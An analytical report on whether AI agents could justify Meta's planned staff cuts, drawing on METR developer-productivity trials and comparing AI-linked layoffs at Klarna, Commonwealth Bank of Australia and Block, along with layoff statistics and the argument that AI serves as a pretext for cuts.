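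The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. They spent time writing instructions, waiting and correcting code that was nearly right, and the tools lacked the programmers' knowledge of large, old projects.

The slowdown is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's agents, but the programmers' mistaken belief is more relevant to Meta. If experienced programmers can misjudge a tool's effect on their own work by almost 40 percentage points, executives who hear their enthusiastic reports can misjudge it too. "Super optimistic" accounts of Claude Code in January were a poor basis for deciding how many people to cut, even if the tool did help.

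METR repeated the trial with the tools of late 2025 and published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Programmers from the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI than without it, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers needed 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to join the second trial and others held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thought the true gain was likely larger than measured. But the first trial had shown that programmers' reluctance to give up a tool doesn't establish how much time it saves.

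If coding tasks take 18% less time, a team that only wrote code could do the same work with 18% fewer people. That is well short of the cuts of up to 60% in Meta's scenarios, which executives were studying when METR published the result. Agents have improved since then, and neither trial covers the models of autumn 2026.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Every test so far concerns tasks, but employers pay people to fill jobs, which contain many tasks that depend on one another. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why high scores on ordinary AI tests have not led to equally large economic effects. Developers often design these tests to compare new models with old ones rather than with people, prefer questions that are easy to grade, and sometimes train models for the test itself.

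In a hypothetical example, a data analyst at a large technology company spends 40 hours a week on five kinds of work. An agent takes over most of the data retrieval and half of the writing. The analyst then needs more time for checking, because they did not write the queries.

| Task | Hours before | Hours with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what colleagues need to know | 6 | 6 |
| Retrieving and combining data | 14 | 3.5 |
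| Checking that the figures are right | 6 | 9 |
| Making charts and writing reports | 8 | 4 |
| Explaining the results and helping to decide what to do | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 28.5 |

The agent saves the analyst 11.5 hours a week, or 29%. It is useful for two tasks that fill 22 hours, or 55% of the week, so a test limited to those tasks would make it look as if more than half of the job could disappear. If the agent did both tasks perfectly and without help, but the analyst still spent nine hours checking, the saving would be 47.5%.

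About seven such analysts could do the work that ten did before. But 29% of a team of two is less than one person, so that team may have to stay at two. If one of the three who leave the team of ten knew that a set of sales figures double-counts refunds, an agent may never learn this unless somebody has written it down.

The time an agent saves may also go into work that nobody did before. If reports become easier to produce, colleagues will ask for more of them. That can be good for the company, but a fast agent may then increase the amount of analysis without reducing the number of analysts.

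Some jobs are much less varied. If another employee spends 36 hours a week retrieving data in a standard format and four hours on everything else, and the agent saves three-quarters of the retrieval time as before, the employee's workload falls from 40 hours a week to 13. A team of ten such employees could shrink to four and still have time for some extra checking. That would be a 60% cut, as in Meta's most drastic scenarios.

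### How the spring verdict holds up in December

In spring 2026, doubts about agents were well founded. The best available evidence suggested that agents gave programmers useful but moderate gains and often failed on tasks of more than a couple of hours. No evidence published by then justified cutting a typical product team by 60%. A smaller cut was easier to defend, especially in teams whose work agents could complete and people could check quickly.

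That judgement no longer describes what agents can do. Failures from March or April are weak evidence about a model released in November. Zuckerberg's July remark, now five months old, was about how fast agents were progressing, and it doesn't prove that they don't work. Agents can now realistically replace some paid human work on self-contained projects with a clear brief.

It holds up better for whole jobs. Epoch's results are the strongest evidence for this, because the models that failed its standard in November were among the best in the world. But Epoch is a small research organisation with demanding standards, and a company that only needs acceptable routine reports might find the same work good enough.

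Even the rapid improvement would have come too late for the November round. Anthropic published Fable 5.2's results on 9 November, and by then Meta would have had to choose whom to lay off. Managers would have based those choices on the weaker agents of the summer and early autumn, or on a guess about the next model. Meta was also moving its employees from Claude to its own tools, which the tests above did not evaluate.

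With agents improving this fast, waiting six months to cut staff is usually a less harmful mistake than cutting too early. The team pays salaries for longer, but it can try the new agents on its own work first. If it cuts too early, it can't easily recover when better agents arrive, because the people who knew its systems have gone.

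## How job cuts tied to AI went at other companies

Meta's second round never took place, so nobody knows how it would have affected the company. Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Block all went further. Klarna kept its AI assistant but started hiring people for customer support again. The bank withdrew its cuts within weeks. Block kept growing after laying off about 40% of its staff, and cut more jobs eight months later.

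### Klarna's customer-service assistant

In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company best known for letting shoppers buy now and pay later, introduced a customer-service chat assistant built with OpenAI. A month later Klarna announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. The company said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people, that they resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%.

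Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year, or about $57,000 for each of the 700 jobs. These figures came from real customers, so they are better evidence than a forecast. But the comparison with human staff may have been unfair, because chat assistants tend to get the easy questions.

Klarna's release did not compare satisfaction on similar questions, so its assistant could have been "on par" with people overall while doing worse than they did on the same kind of question. Suppose two-thirds of customers ask something easy and one-third something hard, and people earn an average rating of 4.5 on the easy questions and 3.5 on the hard ones. Their overall average is 4.17. An assistant that takes only the easy questions and earns 4.2 roughly matches that average, although people earned 4.5 on those questions. Once people handle only the hard questions, their average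 drops to 3.5, which makes the assistant look better still.

Klarna's workforce was shrinking at the same time, from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to the prospectus for its share sale. This decline is largely separate from the 700 jobs, because Klarna outsourced much of its customer service to other firms, though press accounts often combine the two. Its own headcount fell mainly because it stopped hiring in late 2023. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that about a fifth of the staff left each year anyway. At that rate, a company of 5,527 that replaced nobody would shrink to about 3,540 in two years.

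In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost when organising customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. Klarna began a small pilot in which people worked remotely and chose their own hours, and it hoped to recruit students and people in rural areas.

Klarna never withdrew the assistant, although many headlines called the change a reversal. It did give up the idea that AI alone could serve every customer well. In November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million. The company had about 2,900 employees by then.

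Klarna's revenue rose 12% to $1.01 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its net loss shrank, but profit fell short of expectations, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026). RETAIL-NEWS Deutschland's *Payment* (2026) attributes the improvement to a higher volume of payments and to transaction costs that rose more slowly, and reports that Klarna's merchant network grew 59%. These results are weak evidence about the assistant, because a payments company can grow like this even with bad customer service, at least for a while.

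### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, made a far smaller cut and got into trouble much faster. In July 2025 it told 45 call-centre employees that it no longer needed their jobs, after introducing a voice bot to handle incoming calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

That reduction looks too small to justify 45 redundancies. In a standard Australian working week of 38 hours, 45 people work 1,710 hours. Removing 2,000 calls would save that much time only if each call took 51 minutes. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take 333 hours, which is a week's work for about nine people. Even if staff spend only half their paid time on the phone, the reduction covers fewer than 18 jobs. The bank could have justified a larger cut only if the bot had also shortened many of the calls that still reached a person.

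The Finance Sector Union disputed that calls had fallen. Its members said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

On 21 August the bank backed down and admitted that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised to the 45 employees and let them choose between keeping their jobs, moving to other work in the bank and leaving. The bank still pursued AI, and announced a partnership with OpenAI in the same month.

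The employees were lucky to work in a call centre, where a staff shortage makes customers wait longer the same day and everyone who works there knows it. They also had a union that could collect this evidence and a tribunal that could hear it. The bank was able to reverse the decision cheaply because it had not yet lost the people or their knowledge.

### Block's cut of 4,000 people

Block owns Square, which handles card payments for small businesses, and the payment app Cash App. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. Of the three companies' cuts, Block's were the closest to what Meta was planning at the time. Dorsey wanted the whole company to run with far fewer people, whereas Klarna and the bank each had a single task in mind for AI.

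Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* quotes a letter in which Dorsey wrote, "Our business is strong." He argued that AI tools had changed how companies operate and let smaller teams accomplish more. He based this more on where he saw companies heading than on measurements of Block's own work. For 6,000 people to do the work of 10,000, each has to do 67% more.

Dorsey also gave a reason less related to AI. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reports that he blamed the chain of command for slowing the flow of information and wanted fewer bosses. The two reasons can overlap, since AI can pass on some of the information that managers used to. But a company can remove layers of management without AI, as Meta did in 2023.

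Block had also hired too many people in the past. It employed 13,000 in late 2023, when Dorsey admitted that the company had grown much faster than its business. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and another 931 in March 2025, as Baller Alert recounts. Some of the 4,000 jobs it cut in 2026 may have been left over from that expansion.

The company has done well since. The table gives its results for the third quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier.

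| Measure | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $3.24 billion | +22% |
| Gross profit from Cash App | $2.07 billion | +27% |
| Gross profit from Square | $1.16 billion | +14% |
| Adjusted operating income | $923 million | +92% |
| Spending on product development | $636 million | −11% |

商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) concludes from Block's rising gross profit and falling development spending that AI and automation are making up for the lost staff, but the figures don't establish this. Gross profit is revenue minus direct costs, which exclude spending on product development, so cutting engineers can't raise it directly. About three-quarters of the increase came from Cash App, where consumer lending grew 40% to $19 billion. Block can lend more to existing customers without building much. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit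 outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, also mention steady consumer spending.

Companies deduct salaries when calculating operating income, so the layoffs should show up there. The job cuts probably contributed more to the 92% rise than 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) suggests, since it attributes the rise almost entirely to Cash App's lending. Block expects the February restructuring to save $800–900 million a year, or $200–225 million a quarter. Adjusted operating income rose by about $440 million, so the savings could account for around half of the increase if Block has already achieved them in full. At that rate, they would cover the restructuring's $495 million cost in about seven months.

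The main evidence on quality is Dorsey's own account. In August he said that AI was helping Block develop and release products faster with nearly half the staff gone, and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). He now has a commercial reason to say so, because Block has begun selling Builderlab, a platform on which people and AI agents work together, and Block's own success with a smaller staff is the best advertisement for it.

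Some of the possible damage would also take longer than nine months to appear. A good quarter so soon after a cut mostly reflects products that the larger workforce had built. Loan losses were already rising in the third quarter, and Block had to set aside large sums for legal claims. Neither is evidence that the layoffs did harm, and loan losses normally rise when a company lends 40% more.

On 4 November, a day after publishing these results, Block told more employees that they would lose their jobs, according to Baller Alert, which relays a report by Business Insider. The number is not public. The cuts affected customer operations, risk operations and a unit that produces training and other content. In February, Dorsey had defended making one large cut by saying that repeated rounds are "destructive to morale". The new severance package included three months of health coverage instead of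 six.

### How many layoffs employers attribute to AI

Figures on AI-related job cuts across companies usually come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off employees find work and counts the job cuts US employers announce. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) gives the firm's latest AI figures, BenefitsPRO (2025) gives those for the previous year, and CME Group (2026) gives those for May.

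| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | Under 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | About 1,300 at most | 3% at most |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

The annual figure has risen by 160%, but the monthly figures vary widely because a few big announcements dominate them, so a single month is a poor guide to the trend. May and November together accounted for 42% of the 2026 total, and one announcement as large as Block's would have tripled or quadrupled the October figure.

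Even the annual figure is small for the US economy, where employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, mostly without a public announcement. Announced cuts also fell 41% in 2026, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). More than half of that drop came from government, which had announced very large cuts the year before.

Until the autumn, technology companies were the most prominent employers to cite AI for job cuts. In November, insurers and makers of consumer products cited it more often, as part of long-term plans, Andy Challenger of the firm said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut the workforce that makes and ships its products by 20–30% by 2030. A company that spreads a cut over four years can check at each stage whether the automation works, whereas Meta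 had allowed itself ten months from the retreat in Hawaii to the second round.

Such plans also make the count harder to interpret. CME Group warns that the series doesn't separate cuts due soon from those planned for later, so a job that may be cut in 2029 can count the same in November 2026 as one cut that week.

### How many employers rehire

Companies announce layoffs, but few announce that they have filled similar jobs again, so there is less evidence on rehiring. In February 2026 the research firm Gartner predicted that half of the companies that had cut customer-service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027, often under different job titles. The prediction fits Klarna's experience, but it doesn't measure how many companies have rehired.

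In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, 55% of business leaders who had made people redundant because of AI said they had made wrong decisions about it. They did not necessarily want to rehire, since a manager may think the company cut the wrong people and still want a smaller workforce.

Actual employment records show a much lower figure. Visier, a company that analyses personnel data, looked at 142 companies in 2025 and found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer. That figure covers layoffs for any reason, and it doesn't count new people hired for the old jobs, as happened at Klarna.

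The share of employers who rehire can be high even when few people get their jobs back. If each of 45 laid-off employees has a 5.3% chance of returning, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 91%. A survey of such companies could then correctly report that nine out of ten had rehired someone, even though about 19 out of 20 laid-off employees never came back.

### The argument that AI is a pretext

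Challenger's count records the reasons employers give, but they may have others. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) makes this point and quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market research firm Lightcast, who says she does not see employers "replacing" workers en masse in the data. Unemployment was 4.1% in October.

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, thinks some of the announcements are spin. AI is "the kind of thing investors want to hear", he says in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*. Chief executives sound more far-sighted when they attribute layoffs to AI than when they admit they mistakenly hired too many people. Block's shares rose by more than 20% after Dorsey's announcement, which shows that executives have an incentive to cite AI.

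A milder version of the argument is that the cuts are related to AI even though AI isn't taking over the work. CFO Brew describes companies that lay off people in one product area to free money for another where they plan to use more AI. The workers laid off may have skills that AI can't replace.

Employers also have reasons not to blame AI. Blaming AI angers the remaining staff, as Meta found, and can attract politicians' attention. Gergely argues that mass layoffs to make way for AI could lead to stricter employment protection or new taxes on the companies responsible. In its November notice, Block referred to "better tools to handle routine tasks" without mentioning AI. If other employers do the same, the count misses some cuts in which AI played a part.

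AI's share of job cuts rose in 2026 while the total did not. This could mean that employers were blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or that AI was replacing more people while other causes of layoffs eased. 中财网 mentions research in which large companies that adopted AI had relatively high layoff rates and early-career employees suffered more, though companies that are already reorganising may also be the quickest to adopt AI.

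Other companies may have sincerely misjudged what AI could do. Commonwealth Bank seems to have believed its figures about the bot and been wrong. If it had only wanted an excuse to cut surplus staff, it would not have needed overtime to answer the phones. Outsiders can't tell an excuse from a mistake on the day cuts are announced, but they can later, when the work either turns out to have been unnecessary or starts to pile up.

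Human Resources Director suggests a useful test for the day cuts are announced, which is whether the plan can name the work it will redesign. A plan that can't looks much like ordinary cost-cutting. Klarna passes easily. The bank also named the work, but measured it badly. Block's plan was much less specific, and because Block had overhired earlier, the argument that AI was a pretext is stronger there than at the other two. Block's results since February show that it could manage without many of the people it cut, but not whether AI was the reason.

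### How Meta differs

The table compares the size of the cuts and how much more each remaining person has to produce to keep total output the same. It leaves out Commonwealth Bank, whose cut of 45 jobs was about 0.1% of its workforce.

| Company | Reduction in staff | Period | Extra output needed per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | 47% | Almost three years | 90% |
| Block | About 40% | Announced in one day | 67% |
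| Meta, first round | 10% | One day | 11% |
| Meta, one executive's projection | Around 25% or more | Two rounds, six months apart | 33% or more |
| Meta, most drastic scenarios | 60%, some teams only | Not public | 150% |

Block cut two-fifths of its staff, a larger share than Meta is known to have projected for the whole company, and still reported excellent results two quarters later. This is the best available evidence that a deep cut would not have quickly wrecked Meta. Meta's own revenue also grew strongly after its first round of cuts. But in both cases, the early results are weak evidence of how the cuts will affect products in 2028.

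After 2022, Klarna made an even bigger reduction in staff without a mass layoff by not replacing people who left. This took years, and Klarna couldn't choose who left, but it could start hiring again whenever its AI assistant performed poorly. Meta could have reduced its staff the same way, but more slowly. It closed 6,000 vacancies in April, equal to three-quarters of the first round of layoffs.

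Meta's leaders also changed course earlier than those at the other companies. Commonwealth Bank had already told 45 people that they were redundant, and Klarna's service had already got worse. Zuckerberg stopped the second round before Meta had chosen anyone for it, so the company had nobody from that round to rehire or apologize to. Commonwealth Bank learned within weeks that it had been wrong, but Meta can't know whether the November cuts would have worked because it never made them.

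Meta also planned to automate a different kind of work. Klarna and the bank used AI for customer conversations that last a few minutes, come in by the thousand and leave a record of whether the customer called again. Meta's plan targeted engineers and product staff, whose work may take months and whose mistakes can stay hidden for longer, so early measurements are less reliable. Cutting those jobs was also more tempting, because an engineer at Meta costs several times the $57,000 or so a year that Klarna saved for each job its assistant replaced. Tests of agents on real work suggest that by autumn they could handle some of these tasks but seldom a whole job.

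The argument that companies use AI as a pretext for job cuts does not fit Meta well. Meta's spring memo to staff attributed the first round of cuts to efficiency and the cost of other investments, while its internal plans gave AI much of the daily work. If Meta was hiding a motive, that motive was its plans for AI. The idea that companies cut staff to move resources fits better, since Meta transferred 7,000 people to AI work in the same week.

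Meta was also spending far more on AI infrastructure than Klarna or Block. Block's projected savings are about 7% of the $12.63 billion in gross profit it expects for 2026, so its job cuts could improve its finances even if AI contributed nothing to the work. At $400,000 per employee, a full year's saving from Meta's first round is a little over 2% of its capital spending for the year. That could cover very little of the cost of its data centres, so the case for a second round depended much more on whether the agents could do the work.
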